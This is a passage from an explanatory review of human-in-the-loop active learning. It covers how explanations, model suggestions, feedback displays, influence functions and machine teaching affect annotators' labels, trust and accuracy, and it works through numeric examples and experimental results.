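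Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted each model to be deployed. With explanations, the average rose from 2.42 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. This change was 0.70 points more favourable than the change among people who saw only profiles (p = .03), so trust in that group must have fallen slightly, even though the late model was much better. Showing predictions without explanations didn't make trust follow the model's quality either. Half of the participants saw the late model first, so the rise can't come from people getting used to the tool.

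Trust rose only to the middle of the scale, so the explanations seem to have made people wary of a bad model more than confident in a good one. Trust is also the least direct of the three measures of transparency described earlier. Ghai and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the model's answers, so a participant could have given a suitable trust rating without knowing which profiles the model would get wrong.

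Average satisfaction fell from about 4.2 out of 5 with profiles only to 3.7 with predictions and 3.3 with explanations, while mental workload rose from about 2.2 to 2.7 and then 3.1. According to the analysis, satisfaction fell only among people who said they did not much enjoy demanding thinking, and workload rose only among people who already knew something about AI. But the group shown explanations also had to rate each one, so the extra questions could account for part of both differences.

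### How much weight the results can bear

With 12 people in each group, one or two unusual participants can noticeably move an average. Ghai and colleagues also tested, for each of about 11 outcomes, whether the effect of the display depended on the model's stage or on people's task knowledge, experience with AI or liking for demanding thought. That makes about 44 interactions, of which about two would reach the 5% threshold by chance. They report seven at or below the threshold, six of them with p-values between .03 and .05. Seven is more than chance would predict, but any one of them could be due to chance.

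The result on trust deserves more confidence than most because the researchers had predicted it. A questionnaire by Teso and Kersting also gives it some support. They showed 17 students a program that was learning to classify images of nine black or white pixels, where the correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. The three sessions used the same images, predictions and labels, and differed only in the explanations.

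| Explanations in the session | Students who thought the program had learned the correct rule |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 17 |
| Came to highlight the two top corners | 11 of 17 |
| Never settled on the two top corners | 2 of 17 |

In all three sessions, the program got the last two images right, so the students evidently could use explanations to tell whether it was right for the right reasons. This test comes closer to measuring transparency than a trust rating does, because the question was about the rule. But it was very easy, since the rule involved two pixels and the students only had to read.

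### Anchoring

In the late stage of the census experiment, agreement was 12 points higher with explanations than with profiles only, while people's accuracy was less than one point higher. Anchoring, the drift towards the model's answer, could produce this pattern.

Suppose an annotator working alone is right about 70% of the queries, and the model is right about 55% of them. If their errors are unrelated and there are two categories, they agree 52% of the time. Now the screen shows the prediction, and on three queries in ten she simply accepts it. Agreement rises to

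0.3 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.66

and her accuracy falls to

0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.655

On the easier part of the pool, where the model is right 94% of the time, the same habit would raise her accuracy from 70% to 77%. So showing the model's predictions can make annotators more accurate on ordinary examples but less accurate on the queries that uncertainty sampling picks.

Ghai and colleagues found that, compared with predictions alone, explanations made people who had done well in the practice round more accurate and people who had done poorly less accurate (p = .03). When people with poor practice scores agreed with the model, the prediction was more likely to be wrong if they had seen an explanation (p = .05). The researchers had expected explanations to help the least knowledgeable people most. The result makes sense in hindsight, because an annotator can only reject a bad reason if she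 knows what a good one looks like. But splitting 12 people by practice score leaves only about six in each group, so the finding needs support from larger experiments.

Two experiments from 2025 provide some evidence, although they tested suggestions without explanations. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked met this threshold. When other people saw GPT-4's tags on screen, 81% to 87% did. The results differed little between tags shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, and as highlighted buttons.

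The suggestions didn't save any time, but people felt more confident in their answers. The suggestions also changed the labels. Annotators without suggestions applied the tag "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while annotators with suggestions applied it to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its tags were the same in both comparisons. A team that tests a model on labels made with the model's help will overrate it, so the annotators of a held-out sample shouldn't see any predictions.

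Tagging these quotes requires interpretation, so some of the shift may be good tags that people would otherwise have missed. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably make better suggestions. That is less reassuring in active learning, where the program deliberately picks examples that its own learner handles poorly.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, a task with definite answers. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting a figure was less work. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

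People's attitudes to AI, reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted their performance better than demographic factors. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. So two annotators with the same screen and the same knowledge of the task may differ a lot in how much the model influences them.

The model stayed fixed in both experiments. In active learning, a wrong prediction that the annotator accepts becomes a training example, and the model will probably make the same mistake with more confidence next time. Uncertainty sampling is then less likely to select similar examples.

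Ghai and colleagues suggest asking annotators for their own judgement before showing them the explanation, or showing only part of the explanation so that it doesn't give away the prediction. They didn't test either idea. Labelling first seems safer, because the annotator still sees the model's prediction a few seconds later. She may then want to change her label, so the program would have to keep her first answer.

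### Corrections as training data

An explanation also gives the annotator something to correct. The third group in the census experiment could comment on the charts, and left 258 comments over 480 queries. Ghai and colleagues discarded those that only expressed agreement or were otherwise too vague, and sorted the remaining 142:

| Subject of the comment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
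| Removing a feature, adding one or reversing its direction | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing several features | 12 |
| Combinations of features, such as education and age | 10 |
| How the features add up to a prediction | 6 |
| Changes in the explanation over time | 5 |

People who saw only predictions commented mostly on the person's job. Those who saw the chart also questioned the weight given to marital status, age, race and gender. One complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the model had predicted less, which happens when a large negative intercept outweighs the features. Some repeated the same comment on query after query. The program did not use the comments, and giving feedback that has no visible effect can be frustrating.

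Teso and Kersting had already proposed a method, CAIPI, that uses such feedback. The program shows the annotator the query, the prediction and a local explanation. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the right label, as usual. If both the prediction and the explanation are right, she confirms them. In the new case, where the model is right for the wrong reasons, she marks the features that shouldn't matter. The program then makes extra training examples by copying the query several times, changing a marked feature in each copy and keeping the label.

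In the student-loan complaints that all name the same lender, the explanation highlights the lender's name, and the annotator marks it as irrelevant. The program then makes copies of the complaints that name other lenders and labels them all "student loan". The original lender's name now predicts the category less well, so the retrained model relies more on words like "tuition".

In the "red" example, seven rules remain after the annotator labels the small red circle. Suppose the learner's explanation lists all three attributes and she marks size and outline as irrelevant. The program then adds a large red circle, a small red square and a small red triangle, each labelled yes. "Red" is the only remaining rule that includes all three shapes, so one label and one correction achieve what took four labels before.

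A careless correction does correspondingly more damage. If the annotator marks colour by mistake, the program adds small circles in green, yellow and blue, all with the wrong label. Teso and Kersting suggest giving these copies less weight when corrections may be unreliable.

In some cases, no number of labels would be enough to determine which rule a model should learn. Teso and Kersting tried the method on small coloured images that satisfied either both of two rules or neither, so the labels fitted both rules equally well. Corrections steered a model designed to rely on few features towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on a model that tends to spread its weight over many.

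A larger test used photographs of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained on these images was right 48% of the time. When the program added one copy of each training image with a random patch, accuracy rose to 82%.

In both tests, a program supplied complete and correct feedback in place of an annotator. In the clothing test, it corrected every image in the training set. The results show that corrections contain useful information, but they don't show whether people would provide them.

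Annotators might not do so reliably. Under CAIPI, confirming both the prediction and the explanation takes less effort than correcting either, and Beck and colleagues found that a similar imbalance made people accept more errors. CAIPI also depends on annotators accepting a prediction while objecting to its reasons. In the census experiment, people seemed less willing to do this than to reject a prediction while finding its reasons partly sound.

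Marking features as irrelevant also covers only some of the feedback people want to give a model. At most 28 of the 142 comments fit that format, while 81 were requests for more or less weight. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) later extended the method to deep neural networks, and *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a version that lets people correct the importance of any feature.

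### When explanations oversell the model

A local explanation accompanies each query, so the annotator sees reasons only for the examples that the program picks. Suppose the model relies on a lender's name to identify complaints about student loans, and that lender starts selling car loans. The model confidently files the car loan complaints under student loans, so uncertainty sampling leaves them out. The queries come from other lenders' customers, and the explanations highlight "tuition" and "graduated". After 50 sensible explanations, the annotator could reasonably conclude that the model has learned to recognise complaints about student loans.

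Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call this problem *narrative bias*. They measure it as the model's F1 score on the queries minus its F1 score on test data. If the result is positive, the queries make the model look better than it is.

They demonstrated the problem on artificial data, with 100 red points in 25 clusters and 941 blue points scattered around them. Uncertainty sampling kept querying points near the red clusters that the model had already found, and it was still missing others after 140 queries. The model's average F1 score on test data was 0.52, which was 0.34 lower than it appeared from the queries.

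On real data the picture is different. Popordanoska and colleagues also ran their simulations on 15 standard datasets, and in 12 of them uncertainty sampling made the model look *worse* than it was. One of the 12 was the census data that Ghai and colleagues used, with a gap of −0.15. This fits the experiment with people, who agreed with an 80% accurate model only about half the time. The queries flattered the model in all 15 datasets only after the researchers had planted errors by reversing the labels in some regions and giving those regions 25 times the normal weight. (With planted errors, the published gaps go as high as 18, although two F1 scores can't differ by more than 1, so only their direction is informative.)

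Overselling is therefore a risk for models with large regions where they are confidently wrong. An annotator can't tell from the queries whether her model has such regions. The workers who searched for misclassified hate speech found them in real classifiers.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose replacing the local explanations with global ones and letting the annotator choose the examples. After each round of training, the program fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions and prints it as 5 to 30 rules. One rule from a medical dataset predicts death for hepatitis patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with an alkaline phosphatase reading above 73. A doctor could judge that rule without seeing any patients. The annotator looks for a bad rule and supplies an example that contradicts it. In the lender example, a rule that files every complaint that names the lender under student loans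 would reveal the problem.

The rules are only a summary, which limits what an annotator can achieve with them. Let h be the model, g its summary, h* the correct classifier and g* the summary of h*. If L is the share of examples on which two classifiers disagree, then

L(h, h*) ≤ L(h, g) + L(g, g*) + L(g*, h*)

Suppose a summary disagrees with its classifier on at most 10% of examples. Even if the annotator corrects the rules until g and g* are identical, the model could still be wrong on up to 20% of examples. Up to 10 percentage points of that error arise because the rules misdescribe the model, and up to 10 because they oversimplify the correct answer. More rules would reduce both errors but take longer to read.

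In the simulations, the models trained with global explanations averaged an F1 score of 0.70 on the artificial data. On the real datasets without planted errors, they did about as well as models trained by uncertainty sampling, but slightly worse on a few.

The annotator in these simulations was a program that had all the correct labels. It scored every rule against them, picked the worst rule about 90% of the time and returned one of that rule's mistakes. The results held up reasonably well when the researchers made the program less attentive, but they never simulated misreading a rule. A person would have to read all the rules to find the bad one, and some could change after the next label.

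The simulations also can't show that global explanations prevent false impressions. On the census data, for example, the model's F1 score was 0.64. The narrative bias was −0.64 because the simulated annotator picked only examples that the model got wrong, so the F1 score on those examples was zero. The bias measures how well the annotator found mistakes, not what she would have believed about the model as a whole.

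Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using ordinary queries with local explanations most of the time. Because global explanations take so much effort to read, they would show the full list of rules only at intervals or when the annotator asks for it. That seems sensible, though the annotator has to rely on the queries between global explanations.

### Can explanations teach people what a program has learned?

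A correct explanation is useful only if the reader understands it. One strict test is whether people who have read a program's explanation can then do what the program learned to do. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, where they tried to teach people an active learning strategy.

The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. As with the rules in the "red" example, the best test divides the gates that could still be faulty as evenly as possible. A program learned this strategy from examples and stored it as a set of logical rules. Language models then translated the rules into plain English.

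Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 144 people. Forty practised with feedback on their answers but no explanation, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. In the planned analyses, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = .32, .85 and .41).

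Among the 56 people who had done well on the first problem, those with the short expert explanations chose better tests in the circuit problems than either of the other groups (p = .046 and .038). The machine-written explanations were no better than practice alone. Ai and colleagues also divided people by reading time and looked separately at difficult problems, so these subgroup results are best treated as a hypothesis for another experiment. They suggest that the experts kept to the core rule, while the language models wrote long, well-organised texts that took more effort to understand than the problem itself.

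Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, had rated the machine-written explanations highly, and above the templates that researchers had written for earlier teaching experiments. Those ratings poorly predicted what people would learn. They also didn't reliably identify correct explanations. For one of the three teaching tasks, several high-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, so the researchers had to pick a correct one by hand. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in early 2025, and newer models may well write better ones.

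The strategy these people studied also stayed the same across all the problems, whereas an annotator's model changes with every retraining.

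## Showing what each label changed

An annotator labels a complaint as student loans, the program retrains the model, and 40 predictions elsewhere in the pool change. Her label may have caused only a few of those changes, though she would naturally assume it caused them all.

The *effect of a label* is the difference between the model trained with that label and the model trained without it, when everything else stays the same. For a single prediction,

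effect of z on x = P(y|x, D) − P(y|x, D without z)

Here D is the set of labelled examples, z is one of them, and P is the probability that the resulting model gives to category y for example x. The annotator's screen instead compares the model before an update with the model after it. If the program waited for 20 labels before retraining, the other 19 also contributed to the change. Chance contributed too, because a neural network usually starts training from random values and goes through the examples in random order. Two networks trained on the same labels therefore differ slightly, so some predictions near the boundary between categories change even when nobody has added a label.

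### When a label changes nothing

In the "red" example, the simplest display would list the remaining rules and cross out each one that the latest answer eliminated. It would also show when a label eliminated nothing. For example, if the second answer were a no for the large blue triangle, all seven rules would stay on the list.

A rule must require at least one of a colour, an outline and a size. With four colours, three outlines and two sizes, there are 59 possible rules before the first label. After the fourth label, only "red" is left. The table compares the rules each label eliminated when it was added with the rules that would become possible again if the annotator deleted that label at the end.

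| Label | Rules eliminated on arrival | Rules that return on deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle: yes | 52 | None |
| Small green circle: no | 3 | None |
| Large red circle: yes | 2 | Red+small |
| Small red square: yes | 1 | Red+circle |

The label on the small red circle eliminated 52 of the 59 rules, but deleting that label now would change nothing. The large red circle and the small red square have only their colour in common, so their labels are enough to identify "red".

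If the annotator also labelled the large red square "yes", deleting any one of the five labels would leave the rule unchanged, although together they determine it completely. The effects of single labels therefore don't add up to their combined effect. Similarly, in a real project, deleting the label on one complaint can have no effect if near-copies of it remain.

An annotator can follow the model's progress by seeing what each label changed when it was added, but to find a mistake to correct, she needs to know what would change if she deleted a label now. A tool that displays "the effect of your label" should specify which effect it shows.

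### Listing the predictions that flip

The most direct way to find a label's effect is to train the model with and without it and list the predictions that differ. This works well for models that always give the same result from the same data, such as naive Bayes, which classifies text by counting words.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a display of this kind. It looks like an email program with one folder for hockey and one for baseball. Whenever the user files a message, the program updates its predictions for all the others. A green or red arrow marks each prediction whose confidence rose or fell, and hovering over the arrow shows by how much. A grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

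The model estimates how typical a word w is of folder c as

P(w|c) = (1 + occurrences of w in c) / (number of tracked words + occurrences of all tracked words in c)

It multiplies these values for the tracked words in a message, then multiplies the result by the folder's share of the labelled messages. Suppose it tracks ten words, which occur a total of 20 times in each folder, and each folder holds five messages. "Stanley" occurs twice in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, so its values are 3/30 and 1/30. A message that contains "Stanley" once and no other tracked words gets a 75% probability of being about hockey.

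Now the user files another hockey message, which contains "Stanley" three times and no other tracked word. The value for hockey becomes 6/33, and the hockey folder holds six messages against five. The odds are

(6/33) / (1/30) × 6/5 = 6.5

which is a probability of about 87%. A green arrow would appear next to the unfiled message, with a note that confidence had risen by 12 percentage points. The program added only one label and used no randomness, so in this case the change on the screen is exactly the effect of that label on arrival.

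Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Thirty-seven people used a reduced version in which they could only file messages. The other 40 used the full version, which explained its predictions and let them add, remove or reweight the words it tracked.

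| Average result | Filing only | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with the tracked words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with every word in the filed messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The full version improved understanding by 52%, but the test favoured the people who had used that version. They could consult a list of the important words, and most of their advantage came from questions about less obvious words. Few people in either group understood that the number of messages in a folder also matters (the 6/5 in the calculation above). The test also used a new set of messages about swimming and tennis, so it measured whether people understood how the program learns, not what their own model had learned. Because the full version added several features at once, we can't tell from the experiment how much the arrows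 and grey backgrounds contributed.

With a neural network, randomness in training can hide a label's effect in a list of flipped predictions. Suppose that adding a label raises the probability for one complaint by 0.01 on average, while the probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, or seven times the effect. The program would have to train 200 pairs of networks, with and without the label, to reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. These numbers are invented, but one label among hundreds usually has a small effect.

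### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of a label from the finished model, without retraining. For a model trained on n labels,

effect of z on x ≈ −(1/n) × ∇P(y|x) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Each part of the formula has a fairly simple meaning:

- ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It measures how the model's fit to this label would respond to a small change in each parameter, and it is large when the model fits the label badly.
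- H, the Hessian, measures how steeply the average loss over all the labels curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. Where it curves steeply, the other labels hold the parameters in place and a single label can't move them far. That is why the formula uses the inverse of H.
- ∇P(y|x) measures how much the prediction for x responds to each parameter.

A model with one parameter is enough to check the formula by hand. Suppose the model covers only complaints that name a certain lender. Of the 20 such complaints with labels, 15 are filed under student loans, so the model gives each one a 0.75 probability of being filed there. If the parameter is the log-odds of that probability, H and ∇P both equal 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and they cancel. The gradient of the loss is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 for a student-loan label and 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 for any other.

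| Label | Estimated effect | Effect found by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 15 student-loan labels | +0.0125 | 15/20 − 14/19 = +0.0132 |
| One of the 5 other labels | −0.0375 | 15/20 − 15/19 = −0.0395 |

The estimates are about 5% too small, and the error shrinks as the number of labels grows. Labels that go against the majority have three times as much effect as the others, so a list of the most influential labels is a sensible place to look for mistakes.

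The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, with the loss rising in every direction from there. This is true of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, but usually not of a neural network. Suppose "tuition" and "graduated" always occur together in the labelled complaints. A model without the penalty could raise the weight of one word and lower the weight of the other by the same amount without changing any prediction on those complaints. The loss is flat in that direction, so H has no inverse. Large networks have many flat directions, and training often stops at a point where the loss could still fall. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the original formula is undefined under these conditions.

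Programs can still approximate the influence, but the estimate may be badly wrong. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often inaccurate for very deep and wide ones, such as the image classifier ResNet-50. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports that the original version of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

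The usual fix is to replace H with a related matrix that can't have negative curvature, and to add a small constant so that an inverse exists. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the results are still a poor match for retraining, but a much better match for how the current model would change if it had to fit one label slightly better or worse while staying close to its present parameters and predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this version to large language models, for which it remains well defined even when training is incomplete.

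The repaired formula can estimate how strongly a prediction currently depends on an annotator's label, but it can't reliably estimate what the model would have predicted if she had never given that label. Showing her the first estimate as if it were the second would mislead her.

### Tracing a doubtful prediction to an earlier label

Influence estimates can also help an annotator find the old labels behind a prediction she disagrees with. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes CINCER, a program that does this whenever the model's prediction conflicts strongly with a new label.

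Suppose the annotator files a complaint under vehicle loans, but the model gives a probability of 0.70 to student loans and 0.20 to vehicle loans. CINCER subtracts the probability of the annotator's label from the probability of the model's prediction, which gives 0.50. In the experiments, it treated a label as suspicious if the difference was 0.2 or more. CINCER then searches the earlier complaints filed under student loans for the one whose removal would most increase the probability of "vehicle loan". It searches only that category so that the annotator can see why the old complaint supports the model's prediction.

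The system might find a complaint about a car loan from the same lender, which the annotator mistakenly filed under student loans weeks ago. She sees the two complaints side by side and can change either label. If she had seen only the new complaint, she could have confirmed her answer, but the old mistake would have stayed in the training set and made the model more likely to accept similar mistakes later, because they would agree with its predictions.

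Teso and colleagues found that the original influence formula gave unstable rankings of the old labels. They replaced H with another measure of curvature, the Fisher information matrix, and calculated it only for the last layer of the network. For the smaller version of BERT, the full matrix would have about 12 quadrillion entries.

In simulations on five standard datasets with 20% of the training labels corrupted at random, CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than two alternative programs and produced more accurate models. One alternative asked only about the new label, and the other deleted the suspect old example when the new label proved correct. CINCER detected around 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the alternatives, and only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label.

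Random mistakes are relatively easy to find because most similar examples have correct labels. But an annotator who misunderstands a category makes the same mistake repeatedly, so her new labels agree with her old ones and the model is unlikely to flag them. Teso and colleagues suggested checking groups of old labels to deal with such patterns, but did not test this.

The old example may also look irrelevant to the annotator, because unusual examples often have a large influence on predictions for examples that don't resemble them. CINCER could search only similar examples, but it would then sometimes miss the label that matters most.

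### Feedback, control and trust

People often believe their answers change a model even when they have seen no evidence of it. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran two experiments with 180 people each, using messages about hockey and baseball. Everyone reviewed a model's predictions for 20 messages. One third gave the model no feedback, one third confirmed or corrected its predictions, and one third told it which three words in each message mattered most. Half of each group also saw which words the model based its predictions on. The model never changed during the session, but people who gave feedback expected an update after the last message.

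In the first experiment, which used a model that was about 76% accurate, people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more than people who couldn't. Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting. In the second experiment, which used a 94% accurate model, feedback had no overall effect on trust, but people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who could neither give feedback nor see explanations.

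Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked people to predict how the model would now classify a message it had previously misclassified. In the first experiment, 82% of those who had given feedback thought the model would get the message right. Their guess was reasonable, because when the researchers later added each person's 20 labels to the training set, average accuracy rose to about 84%, or about 86% with the suggested words. But 53% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the model to correct itself. One of them thought it would "take what it did wrong, learn from it", although the model had received nothing to learn from during the session.

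Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, reported a less favourable result. They asked 153 people to review three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly marked the faces. The researchers had drawn all the boxes themselves. Some participants only judged whether each photograph was correct. Others also deleted and redrew wrong boxes, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, regardless of what participants did.

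Compared with people who only judged the program, those who corrected the boxes trusted it less and thought it was less accurate (p < .01 for both), even when its accuracy rose. Participants who saw accuracy rise were also more convinced than those who saw it stay the same that the program had used their corrections properly, although it had used none. An improvement on the screen can therefore persuade people that they caused it. To check, they would need to know what the program would have done without their corrections.

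The 2020 experiment couldn't separate the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the corrections mattered. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) varied the two independently, with 107 people and accuracy fixed at 80%. Believing that the program was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed over time, but the difference in their accuracy estimates fell just short of significance, and their trust ratings didn't differ significantly. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that feedback lowered trust. The experiment reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it is only partly a new test.

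Honeycutt and colleagues then repeated the design with passages from history and computer science textbooks, in experiments with 144 and 94 people. Some participants gave the program no feedback, some corrected its labels, and some also edited its list of the five most important words. Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust or perceived accuracy. But in both experiments, people in every group thought the program was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Annotators' impression that a model is improving is therefore weak evidence that their labels are helping.

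| Study | Comparison | Effect of giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Feedback or none | Less frustration, more trust |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | Feedback or none | No overall effect on trust |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Redrawing boxes or only judging them | Less trust, lower accuracy estimates |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces | Redrawing boxes or only judging them | More negative view of changes over time |
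| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, text | Corrections or none | No significant effect |

The differences are probably due largely to the comparison groups. In the experiment with the weak model, people without feedback watched it make mistakes and could not correct them. In the face experiments, everyone could report a mistake, but the feedback group also had to repair it. So the first comparison measures the benefit of having some control, while the second mostly measures the burden of using it.

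Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better after spending time on them. One result with the weak model supports this. People who suggested words rated that model less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, even though they trusted it more. Disappointment is a less likely explanation for the loss of trust in 2020, because people who saw the program improve also lost trust.

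Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) propose that feedback does less harm when it involves judgement, such as choosing important words, than when it corrects obvious mistakes. That may be right, but they acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity separately. The text experiments showed people the reasons for each prediction and the face experiments did not, which may also explain the difference.

None of these experiments on trust showed people a real effect of their feedback. EluciDebug did, but its evaluation did not measure trust. A more direct test would give two groups the same model and queries, show only one group what each label changed, then ask both to predict what the next label would change.

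### Labelling for the display

Seeing a label's effect immediately can tempt annotators to over-correct. Suppose 20 labelled complaints name a lender and nine of them concern student loans. The one-parameter model gives every complaint about that lender a student-loan probability of 0.45, so it never predicts "student loan" for them. The annotator notices one misclassified student-loan complaint and adds student-loan labels for other complaints about the lender until the prediction flips. This takes three labels, which raise the probability to 12/23, or 0.52.

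All three labels may be correct, but they have flipped the prediction for every other complaint about that lender. If the pool contains 200 of these and 45% concern student loans, errors rise from 90 to 110. A display limited to the complaint in front of her would show only a success. With a list of all 200 flips, she would at least see that her labels had changed other predictions, though she would still have to check whether those predictions had improved.

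In standard active learning, the program chooses the examples, so she has fewer chances to do this. She could still let the display influence her answers to borderline queries. For the complaint about the car-loan company that calls at work, she might pick whichever label moves the other predictions the way she wants.

Seeing the effects of their actions may also lead people to favour whatever works fastest. In the EluciDebug study, each action by users of the full version improved the model about twice as much as an action by people who could only file messages. But the full-version users filed only about a quarter as many messages, and three of them filed none. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the models on every word in the filed messages, the group that could only file messages had the better models. The researchers suspect that the word-editing tools discouraged people from labelling.

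EluciDebug has an unlimited undo button for changes to its word list, because Kulesza and colleagues recognised that feedback can make predictions worse. The user can also see what a change did by undoing it and watching which predictions go back. To offer undo with a neural network, the program would have to save the earlier model, because retraining on the old labels might not reproduce it.

### The cost of an immediate answer

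Showing the effect of each label as it arrives requires updating the model after every label. Updates that take an hour are not unusual, and at that rate 500 labels would require about three weeks of continuous training. This doesn't include training a second model to show what would have happened without each label.

A team can save most of that time by leaving a large network unchanged and retraining only a small model on top of it, as Teso and colleagues did with newsgroup posts. They used a language model to convert each post into numbers, reduced these to 100 features, and trained a small network to classify the posts from those features. They could retrain the small network from scratch after every new example on a 12-core computer without a graphics processor.

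If the small model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the influence formula's assumptions also hold, and two training runs on the same labels give essentially the same result. The display would then describe the small model accurately, but an individual label could have a different effect if the team later used the same labels to train the whole network.

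## Deciding what to label next and when to stop

An annotator who knows the model's state could pick the next example herself when she sees a gap that the queries are missing, and she could stop labelling once the model is good enough.

### Teaching compared with querying

Suppose an agency sorts 1,000 complaints by the amount of money in dispute and treats every complaint above a certain amount as urgent. The learner knows there is a cutoff but not where it is. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two labels, one for the largest complaint that isn't urgent and one for the smallest that is, because the cutoff must lie between them.

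An active learner would start with the complaint in the middle. Each label halves the number of possible positions for the cutoff, so finding it takes about 10 labels (log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10). If the program draws complaints at random, the learner can't determine the cutoff until it has labels for the two complaints next to it, which takes 667 labels on average. After 10 random labels, about 180 complaints could still fall on either side of the cutoff.

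Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) point out in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* that an ideal teacher never needs more labels than an active learner. Once an active learner has found the right rule, its queries and their answers form a list of labelled examples that fits only that rule. A teacher could have given the learner the same list, and she can often find a shorter one because she knows the answers in advance.

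The size of the advantage depends on the kind of rule. Cakmak and Thomaz consider rules that specify some of six yes-or-no features. An ideal teacher can convey any such rule with at most seven examples, while an active learner that starts with no examples may need from 10 to 64. The hardest rules specify all six features, because only one of the 64 possible objects fits and the learner may have to query nearly all of them to find it. If the learner is first shown an object that fits, it needs at most six queries, one for each feature. One well-chosen example from the annotator can therefore save dozens of queries.

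### When the teacher can't see how the learner generalises

The two-label lesson works only if the teacher knows where the cutoff is and that the learner is searching for a cutoff on the amount in dispute. If the learner sorts complaints by length instead, the same two labels may teach it very little.

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much teaching depends on knowing the learner's method. In a small version of its example, six items have three measurements each. The items (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) belong to the category, and the other three, which have the same numbers with negative signs, don't. The learner sets a cutoff on one of the measurements, but the teacher doesn't know which.

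If the learner uses the first measurement, the teacher only needs to label (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3), because these items lie closest to the boundary. If it uses the second, she only needs to label (2, 1, 3) and its negative. If she doesn't know which measurement it uses, she has to label all six items. If she left out (1, 2, 3), for example, a learner that uses the first measurement might put its cutoff at 1.5 and get that item wrong, and leaving out any other item carries a similar risk. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows neither the learner's method nor its predictions may have to label the entire pool, however large it is.

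The teacher can do much better if she can quiz the learner. In one procedure, the teacher checks the learner's prediction for every item after each round of training and doubles the weight of the items it got wrong. When an item's weight passes a random threshold, the teacher gives the learner the correct label. Items that the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the most likely to become teaching examples.

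For the 1,000 complaints, their formula guarantees success with 90% probability using at most about 210 labels on average. That is far more than two, but the number grows slowly with the number of complaints, reaching about 690 for a million. In practice the procedure can do better than the guarantee. On one set of 4,000 artificial points, 19 labels brought the learner within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, also found that quizzes help when the teacher and the learner represent the examples differently.

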